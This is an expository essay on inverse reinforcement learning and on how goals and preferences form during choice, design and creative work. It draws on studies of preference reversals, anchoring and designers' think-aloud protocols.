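# Goals that form during exploratory and creative work, and what they mean for inferring rewards from behaviour

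## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. These methods use a record of behaviour and a model of how people choose to compute which preferences would best explain the record. Economists have long analysed data on people's choices in a similar way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two traditions, which both infer preferences from choices over time and assume that people choose to maximise an expected reward. This assumption suits a commuter driving to work, but it is less obviously right for people who draw, design, write or explore, since they often decide what they are trying to achieve while they work.

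Suppose a person rearranges a desk without a clear idea of the result. They move the monitor to the window, back to the wall, then to the window again, and they take down a shelf. After half an hour they stop and leave the desk as it is. An onlooker could reasonably infer that the person likes the final layout better than the ones they gave up, but would find it much harder to tell whether the person wanted that layout at the start.

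*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a person arranging a desk. A robot that assumes people choose well, apart from occasional mistakes, will conclude that they prefer the layout they try most often, and it will be wrong about someone who is experimenting to see what works. The person in this example already has a preference but hasn't discovered it yet. The same sequence of moves could also come from someone who had no such preference at first, and who came to want a desk for drawing only when a missing shelf left a stretch of empty surface in good light.

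### States, actions, policies and rewards

IRL takes its vocabulary from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. A state describes how things stand at one moment; for the desk, it might list the position of every object. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as moving the lamp. The model also includes the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities matter little when arranging a desk, but they matter when driving on ice. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if it does not change over time. A reward function assigns each state or action a number that represents how much the person wants it.

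People often do things they do not want for their own sake. For example, someone might take down a shelf to gain room, even though it makes a mess. The model accounts for this with the value of an action, written $Q$, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect later if they act as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for somewhat less with each step of delay. Taking down the shelf can therefore have a low immediate reward but a high value.

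In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer finds a good policy by trial and error. This works for chess because, as Rawat and Rust note, a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. But for driving, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) pointed out that it may be difficult to write down exactly how a driver should trade off everything that matters on the road. We can, however, watch an expert drive, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the expert's behaviour.

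Inferring the reward is useful because it generalises to new situations better than the behaviour does. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it copies an expert's turns, it can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has inferred that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. In the largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of, a team fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

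### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

The person whose behaviour is on record is the demonstrator, and the system that does the inferring is the observer. (An assistant goes a step further and acts for the person on the strength of what it has inferred.) The observer needs some rule that connects rewards to choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the behaviour to be optimal. Real drivers are less reliable than that, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned to a probabilistic model of choice. What Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe as the standard model is the Boltzmann model, under which a person picks better actions more often, with probability rising exponentially in their value:

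$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action the person takes, and $R$ is a candidate reward function. $Q_R(s,a)$ is the value of that action if $R$ is what the person wants. $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and the sum runs over every available action $b$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random. If two layouts of the desk differ in value by 1, a person with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better one about 73 percent of the time, and a person with a $\beta$ of 3 picks it about 95 percent of the time.

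Researchers interpret the randomness in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treat the parameter as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. In the economic tradition, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the person chooses perfectly but seems inconsistent because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. Neither interpretation accounts for someone who moves the monitor to find out whether they would like it there.

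Ramachandran and Amir then put the choice rule inside Bayes' theorem:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The record $D$ is a list of $n$ states $s_i$, each with the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took there. The prior, $P(R)$, is the probability that the observer gives to $R$ before seeing any behaviour, and the posterior, $P(R \mid D)$, is the probability after seeing the record. The symbol $\prod$ denotes the product of the choice probabilities for every step in the record. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for each candidate and rescales the results to sum to one.

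Suppose the observer of the desk considers two goals equally likely, that the person wants the monitor by the window or that they want it by the wall. If $\beta$ is 1 and the preferred spot is worth 1 more than the other in either case, a single choice of the window multiplies the odds that the person wants it there by about 2.7, which raises the probability to 73 percent. Five such choices raise it above 99 percent. The calculation is the same whether the person was carrying out a plan or trying things out.

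The result is a distribution over rewards because behaviour seldom singles out one. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a tiny world in which an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, its usual action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The agent may value the state it returns to, or one of the states it can reach from there. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell's remedy, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, included a penalty on large rewards, which favours reward functions that are non-zero in only a few states. However, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) stresses that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy would not determine the reward, and that the remaining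 candidates can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. This ambiguity exists even when the demonstrator has a definite goal, so it is not evidence that the demonstrator lacked one.

### Four assumptions inside the formula

The formula is short, and it is easy to read past what it takes for granted about the person.

The first assumption is that the reward exists before the behaviour. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the expert's reward function is drawn from a prior distribution, and the expert then acts on it. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise has the expert optimise a "fixed but unknown ground truth reward function", where "unknown" means unknown to the observer. Early authors started from this assumption because they had in mind experts who came to a task with a goal, and Abbeel and Ng thought the difficulty was writing that goal down.

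Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward stays the same. The same $R$ appears in every factor of the product, so the first move and the last count equally as evidence about it. Ramachandran and Amir required a stationary policy, one that does not depend on what the expert did or saw earlier, because the probability of a whole record then splits into independent factors, one for each step. This assumes more than a constant reward, since someone who wants the same thing throughout but gets better at obtaining it will also change policy. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Michini and How observed that the algorithms of the time looked for one reward function to explain all the observations.

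IRL also makes assumptions about what the demonstrator knows. The observer calculates $Q_R$ as if the person already knew $R$ and chose by it. Ramachandran and Amir rule out an expert who sometimes acts at random to explore, because an action's value helps predict the choice only if the person was choosing for value. They allow an expert who learned the task earlier, provided the learning is over. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that IRL usually also assumes the expert has an accurate and complete picture of how the task works, which a person can lack while still knowing what they want.

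Finally, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the true reward is among the observer's candidates. Bayes' theorem cannot give any probability to a reward that the prior leaves out. Abbeel and Ng took the expert's reward to be a weighted sum of features known in advance, so the observer only has to find a few weights. Ramachandran and Amir's broadest priors allow any number for any state, but the states still depend on how the observer describes the world. If the description of a sketch records its outlines and omits the shading, no candidate reward can express a wish for a darker sky.

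### Known, unknown and emerging goals

Some of these assumptions can hold while others fail, and the consequences depend on which ones fail. In the first case, a person has measured the room, drawn a plan and now puts everything where the plan shows it. This person knows their goal, and the goal is fixed, meaning that it exists before the observed behaviour and stays the same throughout it. If the observer's list is good enough, all four assumptions hold, and a move that does not fit the plan really is a slip.

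A person can also pursue a fixed goal under self-uncertainty, meaning they are unsure what their own goal or taste is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) formalises this case. A learner receives rewards from a true reward function that is fixed from the first step, and gradually learns to act well by it, while a predictor sees only the learner's actions. The paper's everyday example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the most enjoyable. Because the demonstrator does not know the reward function at the start, their policy changes as they learn, which violates the assumption that it is stationary.

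Behaviour can also change for other reasons. Giles and Chan mention a person demonstrating a task to a robot who gets quicker as they learn how the machinery works, and a person labelling images who misreads the instructions at first. Neither person's goal has necessarily changed, so a change in behaviour alone is weak evidence that the person wants something different.

An emerging goal forms during the activity, whereas a fixed but unknown goal exists from the start. The early moves may look the same in either case. If the person at the desk had a hidden taste, there was already an answer to which layout would suit them best, though they could not have given it. If the goal emerged, there was no answer yet, and the eventual answer might have been different if another piece of furniture had come down first. An observer that applies the formula to the early moves is then estimating a goal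 that does not yet exist, even though the posterior still sums to one.

An emerging goal may still be on the observer's list, since a person can come to want a layout that the observer had considered all along. The list may also omit a goal that someone has held for years. Someone whose goal emerges as they work can still have wanted things from the start. They may have disliked clutter and wanted a desk they could work at by noon.

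### Goals and preferences

A goal is what a person is trying to bring about. A preference is a ranking of options, such as this lamp over that one. A reward function doesn't separate the two, because it assigns every option a number, which produces a ranking whether or not the person is trying to achieve anything in particular. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest representing a goal with a prior under which most states have low or negative rewards and the few goal states have high ones. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe propose that human onlookers also infer goals in this sense, by expecting people to plan more or less rationally and reasoning back from an action to the goal and beliefs behind it.

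In the Google Maps trips, a traveller's destination is a goal, while the weight the traveller gives to traffic, hills or scenery is a preference. Someone who knew only the destination or only the weights could not work out the other.

A person can have a settled goal and unsettled preferences, or the reverse, so evidence about one bears only partly on the other. Someone who has wanted a desk to draw at from the start may still rank two lamps differently depending on how the question is put. Someone whose liking for daylight and clear surfaces holds steady all morning can form a new goal in that time. Goals and preferences do affect each other. Someone who has decided to draw will rank lamps by their light, and someone who keeps choosing the brighter lamp may conclude that the desk is for drawing. Evidence that people form preferences while choosing therefore makes it more plausible, but does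 not establish, that they form goals while working.

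## How preferences are built during choice

Psychologists and economists have mostly studied how preferences form by giving people simple decisions, such as which of two bets to play or how much to pay for a bottle of wine. People's answers often depend on how the experimenter asks, which should not happen much if they already know what they prefer. Many psychologists have concluded that people form some preferences while making a choice or judgment, rather than retrieving them from memory, and call these constructed preferences.

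### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They showed people pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each.

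Someone who prefers the safer bet should choose it and put a higher price on it. Many participants chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the long shot. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report for their three experiments.

| Participants and stakes | Price requested | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot |
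|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness is an obvious explanation, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which everyone has one true ranking but sometimes gives the wrong answer, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. If $p$ is the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, the model implies

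$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers in which a person chose the safer bet and priced it higher, $b$ is the share in which they chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, $c$ is the share in which they chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher, and $d$ is the share in which they chose the long shot and priced it higher. In the first experiment the right-hand side is about 0.29, but $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, its value when $p$ is one half. The result was also too high in the other two experiments. Even if $p$ were one half, errors should produce both kinds of reversal equally often, whereas $b$ was 43 percent and $c$ was 3 percent. Participants also did not seem indifferent, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they went on to reverse them.

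Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when they compare two bets. In the second experiment, people chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34 percent of the time when the safer bet did. The difference in losses did not affect the prices they gave. The difference in winnings affected their prices but not their choices. One participant explained that the value of a bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

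People with reversed preferences can lose money without playing either bet. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safer bet three times, but ended up pricing the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. Given those answers, the student should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 400. The experimenter would then own both bets again, and the student would have lost 150 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed 11 of the 14 participants in the third experiment about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more after hearing about this kind of trade. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

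These results are a problem for inferring a reward function. An observer who saw only the student's choices would conclude that the student valued the safer bet more, while one who saw only the prices would conclude the opposite. Each observer might predict further answers of the same kind quite well.

### Slovic's account of construction

Economists suspected that the experiments were at fault. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen reasons why reversals might not matter to economics. They designed new experiments to rule these out, but the reversals remained. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino and found that gamblers made reversals too. For one typical pair of bets, 87 percent of the gamblers who chose the safer bet asked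 a higher price for the long shot.

Slovic concluded that people build their preferences with whatever methods suit the task, such as adjusting from a starting number or relying on the most important attribute, rather than simply reading them off a "master list". This claim covers decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, like those about jobs, homes and surgery. It does not imply that people have to work out whether they like something familiar, such as the coffee they have drunk every morning for twenty years.

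The effect also appears outside gambling. In a study of highway safety that Slovic describes, 67 percent of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make them equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People can easily justify a choice by saying it saves more lives, but filling in a number forces them to trade lives against money.

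Preference reversals do not rule out a consistent underlying ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a fixed sum of money to the usual pair of bets and asked people to choose between all three. Slovic reports that only 10 percent of the reversals involved circular choices, in which someone prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Nearly two thirds came from people overpricing the long shot, meaning they preferred the price they had stated for the bet to the bet itself. So most of these people chose consistently but had trouble turning their preferences into prices. Slovic cautions, though, that this does not make the choices their "true" preferences.

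### An arbitrary start followed by consistent answers

People asked to price something have to answer even if they have no settled value for it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, studied where such answers come from. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether one of their answers would count as a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

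Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the lowest fifth, although the digits should have made no difference. The averages for an ordinary bottle of wine were $28 and $9. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall price level is arbitrary but the differences between prices make sense.

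They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, and the digits happen to be 25. The range does not settle whether to buy at $25, but the person has to answer. If they say yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and they will price the ordinary wine at $25 or more and the better wine higher still. Their later answers are consistent with the first, even though the first could easily have been different.

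Ariely and colleagues then used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants could sample beforehand. They asked some people whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. The lowest payment people then said they would accept averaged 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second. Both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer sounds. In another experiment, participants heard three different noises, paired with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. The first number had more influence than the latest one. By the third noise everyone had seen all three sums, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who started with 90 asked for 63.

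The suggested payment changed what people charged for the noise but did not significantly change how much they disliked it, as measured by where they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Anchors can also affect trade-offs that don't involve money. Ariely and colleagues asked people to trade minutes of noise against a drink of vinegar and Gatorade. People who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

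Later research found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product study with random numbers from a computer and found very weak effects at most. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found clear effects in three new experiments and could not trace the disagreement to differences in procedure. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the stated value. When the anchor was openly random, the correlation was 0.21, which means the anchor accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in people's prices. The correlations in the original product study were 0.32 to 0.52. So anchors probably influence valuations, but by less than the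 threefold differences in the original study suggest.

### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott later offered a different explanation, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. Early inconsistencies reflect inexperience and should fade. This is close to the case of a fixed goal under self-uncertainty, where the person already has a goal but has yet to learn what it is.

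Some experiments support Plott. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Repetition or trading alone may not be enough, since reversals appeared in an earlier experiment where participants could trade their bets.

Ariely and colleagues looked for the same fading in their noise experiments, but people who had started with different anchors did not move towards a common price over nine trials. In a further experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against each other to be paid for listening, and the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group grew more alike, but the average payment per noise was 59 cents in groups with a high anchor and 8 cents in groups with a low anchor.

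Neither set of results settles the matter. Participants in the noise experiments had practice and real money at stake, but they were not penalised for inconsistency as participants were in the experiments that eliminated reversals. Yoon and colleagues also note that another team failed to replicate the effect of anchors on payments for unpleasant noises. But people who lose money whenever their answers conflict have good reason to adopt a rule and stick to it, whether or not it matches a taste they already had. Consistency after practice is therefore weak evidence that people have discovered an existing preference. It would be stronger evidence if people who started from different places ended up with the same preference.

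### Reasons that gain weight as one option pulls ahead

People can also change how they judge an option's attributes while they are deciding. In experiments by Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, people rated features of a job, chose between two job offers, and rated the features again around the time they decided. In the second ratings, they valued the advantages of the job they favoured more and considered its drawbacks less serious. Much of this shift happened before the decision, so people were not merely justifying a choice they had already made.

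In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested how long the shift lasts. They asked 28 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and to rate features of possible jobs from −5 to 5. The students then chose between jobs at two invented department stores. Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, but a salary slightly below average and little holiday. Bonnie's Best offered more pay and holiday, but a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. Before the choice, the students' ratings favoured the job they later chose by an average of 0.41 points. This rose to 0.95 just after the choice and fell to 0.10 a week later.

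A second experiment, with 82 students and an additional pair of jobs, used a delay of at most 15 minutes. For the new pair, the chosen job's average advantage rose from 0.84 to 1.56 and fell back to 1.01 within ten minutes. Three of the four groups of choosers returned to about where they had started, but the group that chose Bonnie's Best still strongly favoured it in their ratings.

Simon and colleagues explain the shift as a two-way process. Liking an option's features makes a person favour that option, and favouring it makes them like its features more, until one option is far enough ahead to choose with confidence. The process amplified people's existing preferences but did not reverse them. This fits a fixed taste that is temporarily exaggerated, and an observer who measured it at the moment of decision would overestimate how much the person cared.

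Two details weaken the case that everything returns to normal. Students in the first experiment also rated how much weight each feature deserved, from 0 to 8. The weight they gave to the drawbacks of their chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.6 and was still only 4.8 a week later. The wording of the questions also changed. At the point of decision the questions named the employer, so students may have judged the cubicle at Bonnie's Best less harshly because they knew it came with a higher salary. The questions before and after did not name an employer, and this alone could make ratings rise and then fall. Simon and colleagues doubt that it would move all the features in the predicted direction. (A statistical artefact can also mimic preference change in studies that compare ratings before and after a choice.)

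### Objectives that people recognise but do not list

People may also fail to mention things that matter to them. In experiments that Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney published in 2008, people listed their objectives for a decision of their own, then marked the relevant objectives on a longer list. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked, and they considered the missing ones about as important as those they had thought of themselves.

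This would be a problem for an assistant that only asked people what they wanted. But when someone ticks an objective on a list, it is hard to tell whether they already wanted it or came to want it on reading the list. One person choosing a flat may already have wanted quiet neighbours but forgotten to mention them. Another may never have thought about having a balcony, and come to want one on reading the word. Both would tick the box and might rate the objective as equally important.

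*Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (Carenini and Poole, 2002) describes Keeney's method of value-focused thinking, in which people work out what they want before they settle on a set of options. The method includes techniques for uncovering hidden objectives. It also separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from those that only help to achieve something else. For example, someone who lists a short commute may really want more time at home.

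### Two meanings of "constructed"

In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010) distinguish two meanings of "constructed". The first is that a preference changes with the context. They think preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of a judgment, including the person's current goals. The second is that a person calculates a preference when they need it. Warren and colleagues think many preferences are constructed in this sense too, to a degree that depends on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

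A preference that someone calculates on the spot can still express a fixed taste. Suppose someone choosing a desk layout has always cared three times as much about daylight as about free surface, and is comparing two layouts they have never seen before. If the first scores 2 for daylight and 1 for surface, and the second scores 1 and 3, they can work out that the first is worth 7 and the second 6. This ranking is new, but it follows from weights they already had. A reward function is a rule for scoring options in this way, so inverse reinforcement learning does not require people to keep a list of ranked options in their heads.

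People can also miscalculate, and their mistakes may depend on the context. If someone prices a bet by starting from the largest number they see, their prices will change with the way they are asked, even if their taste for risk stays the same. Sensitivity to context therefore doesn't by itself show that a taste is missing. It is stronger evidence if it persists when people have the information, time and incentive to correct any mistakes.

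The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson has defended the idea of inherent preferences, which exist before a choice and may stay dormant until a person encounters something that satisfies them. For example, a person could be disposed to like a food before tasting it. Anchoring experiments are poorly suited to finding such dispositions because they compare the averages of groups that saw different numbers, and one person's existing taste has little effect on a group's average. But trying something does not always reveal a taste. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

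Hill (2008) argues in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)* that fixed preferences would require a complete and stable ranking of everything we want, and that people often have good reason not to have one. If so, an observer cannot assume that someone without such a ranking has merely failed to find it.

### Choosing from a list and making something new

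In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the options. Participants chose between two bets, priced six products or compared two job offers, and they could not combine the offers or add a third. They also usually knew their task, which was to pick the option they liked best or name an honest price. Their preferences could change during the experiment, but they had little opportunity to form a new goal.

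Value-focused thinking comes closer to creative work, because people use their objectives to come up with options. In Carenini and Poole's example, someone who receives an attractive job offer should first decide what they value in a job and then think about which jobs to look for, instead of comparing the offer with their current job. But this still assumes that the person can work out their objectives before the options exist. Someone sketching a chair creates the options by drawing them, and a line that makes the seat too low may give them the idea of a chair for a child. Researchers have had to watch artists and designers at work to find out how often goals form this way.

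## How goals form in drawing, design and writing

Researchers who want to see goals form have to record what people do and think while they are making something. Many ask participants to talk as they work, then cut the recording, called a think-aloud protocol, into short segments and code each by type, such as gathering information or setting a goal. Others film people drawing and question them afterwards, or log every keystroke. These records contain many goals that people adopted partway through, but they are less reliable for finding when a goal began.

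### Art students and 27 objects

In 1964 the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels watched 31 art students each draw a still life. Sawyer describes the set-up in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. The students came one at a time to a studio that held 27 objects, among them a glass prism, some grapes, an antique book and a gearshift made of steel. They chose as many as they liked, arranged them on an empty table and had an hour to make a drawing, while a researcher took notes in the corner.

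About half of the students quickly settled on an arrangement and sketched a rough outline, then spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others picked objects up and turned them over, rearranged them, switched materials, erased what they had drawn and started again. Some experimented for as long as 50 minutes and had to rush to finish. This way of working became known as problem finding, because these students spent much of their time deciding what to draw as well as how to draw it.

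Five artists and art critics then rated the drawings separately for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, as Abdulla (2016) reports in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*. Students who explored more while working out what to draw tended to produce more original drawings, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. The sample was only 31 students, all of them men, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.75.

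Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked whether they still made art, had dealers or gallery shows, or had sold any paintings. According to Sawyer, the more exploratory students had been far more successful. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art. But the researchers did not assign students to explore more or less, so exploring may not have caused the success. The students who cared most about art may have explored more in the studio and also persisted longer afterwards.

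Later studies found a weaker link on average. In *Problem Finding and Creativity*, Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018) combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32, so problem finding accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in creativity. For studies of art and music, the average was 0.20. Most of the 196 correlations came from tests of creative thinking or personality. Only 35 concerned something that participants had made, and these averaged 0.25.

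Even the average of 0.22 needs some caution. One study of 2,636 people had a correlation of 0.99, and without it the average falls to 0.20. Abdulla also found that the results were lopsided, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The results varied far more than chance would explain. Bouchard and Drauden, using a method similar to the art-student study's, found that people who explored more when formulating a problem did worse at solving it. Brinkman asked high school students to compose music for well-defined and ill-defined problems and found no significant difference between the results. Rostan found that acclaimed artists and scientists spent a greater share of their time finding the problem than merely competent ones did.

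Even a strong correlation would not show that the exploring students had no goal at first. A student who had always liked contrasts of texture might have handled twenty objects before finding that the gearshift and the grapes went well together, like the person rearranging a desk in Chan and colleagues' example. Another student might not have had such a contrast in mind until both objects were on the table. A researcher watching them would see much the same behaviour in both cases.

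Even the students who settled on an arrangement in a few minutes formed part of their goal in the studio, because nobody could have planned to draw that gearshift beside that prism before seeing them. A quick start therefore doesn't show that a student arrived with a goal. These students brought the assignment to draw a still life and something more general, such as a habit of composing in a certain way.

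### Nine designers and a litter bin

It is hard to tell what someone is trying to achieve from notes on what they do with their hands, so studies of designers have relied more on talk. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, analysed the protocols of nine industrial designers with between 5 and 20 years of professional experience. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, as an outside consultant to a small maker of plastic bins. An experimenter had information sheets on topics such as materials, the client's views and a survey of passengers, and handed each one over only when the designer asked about its topic. If a designer was silent for more than 30 seconds, the experimenter encouraged them to keep talking.

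In the 26th minute, designer 3 thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train. The designer asked whether this went beyond the assignment, and remarked that assignments are often too narrow and that they liked to manipulate them. The designer then realised that trains already got rid of waste through the toilets, and asked how those worked. The toilets were just holes that opened onto the rails. The designer had just proposed much the same thing for litter, but was shocked by the toilets and found them ugly and primitive. They adopted the new goal of changing the toilets too, and began to design a container that would suck in all the litter and compress it. After some sketching, they asked to speak to the railway about their interpretation of the assignment.

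This is good evidence of an emerging goal because the designer learned only during the session that the toilets empty onto the track, and could not have been trying to stop it before then. The designer's distaste for crude solutions was probably much older, and a broad enough goal, such as making trains more pleasant, would include the toilets. But in the first 25 minutes of the session, an observer could not have found a wish to redesign the toilets, and the designer could not have reported one.

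Designer 4 expanded the task and later narrowed it. In the 20th minute, they noticed that the brief asked for a litter system, which meant getting litter out of the train as well as into a bin. They added the method of emptying the bins to the task, but later decided to keep the existing method. They then dropped the idea of building the bin into the seat because they were short of time. An observer who saw only the finished design might wrongly conclude that designer 4 preferred a bin separate from the seat.

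Five design teachers rated the nine designs on a scale from 1 to 10. Designer 3 scored highest for creativity, with 7.6, and designer 4 scored highest overall, with 7.0. Dorst and Cross found that all nine designers interpreted the assignment quite differently, depending on their resources, their abilities and what they wanted from the project. The designers adjusted their interpretations almost constantly as they worked.

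### How the problem and the solution change each other

Designers often describe a creative idea as a leap from a problem to its solution. Dorst and Cross prefer a model by Maher, Poon and Boulanger in which the two develop together, which they call co-evolution. The problem space, $P$, is the designer's current understanding of the task, including what the design has to achieve. The solution space, $S$, holds the designer's ideas for achieving it. One round of the process looks like this, with the numbers in brackets marking successive versions of each space:

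$$P(t) \rightarrow P(t+1) \rightarrow S(t+1) \rightarrow S(t+2) \rightarrow P(t+2)$$

Dorst and Cross illustrate the model with the problem of newspapers. The designers first explored the task, $P(t)$, by asking a fairly standard set of questions. They seemed to compare the answers with what they expected from such a project, and noted whatever surprised them. Several of the surprises concerned newspapers, which made up 40 percent of the contents of the bins. Passengers also left them on the luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. Once a designer connected these facts, the task had a partial structure, $P(t+1)$, centred on newspapers.

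That structure suggested the core of a solution, $S(t+1)$, which was to keep newspapers out of the bin because putting them in and getting them out again was so much trouble. The designer then made the idea more definite, $S(t+2)$, for example as a rack attached to the bin. Finally, the designer redefined the problem around the new idea, $P(t+2)$, and checked whether earlier ideas still fitted. Adding a rack, for example, means that the designer has to think about who will empty it. The process continues until the problem and the solution match, though the match may be temporary.

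In the co-evolution model, the designer judges a solution by the current requirements, and working on the solution can change those requirements. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, reaching a state does not change the reward function. The co-evolution model only describes how requirements change. It gives no probability that a designer will notice a particular fact or revise a particular requirement, so researchers cannot test it as Lichtenstein and Slovic tested their model of errors in choosing between bets.

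All nine designers decided that newspapers should be kept separate, and so did all 21 students who had done the same assignment in an earlier study. The professionals were very enthusiastic about the idea, and each thought it was original. A goal can therefore emerge during the work and still be predictable. Someone who had read the information sheets beforehand could have guessed that designers would want this, even though no designer could have wanted it before learning about the litter.

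These designers all drew on the same information, which is enough to explain why they agreed. Agreement of this kind is therefore not always a sign that people have discovered a preference they already had. The designers also agreed only in part, since some added a newspaper holder to each litter bin, while another placed a rack on the end wall of each compartment.

### Designers who start from a solution

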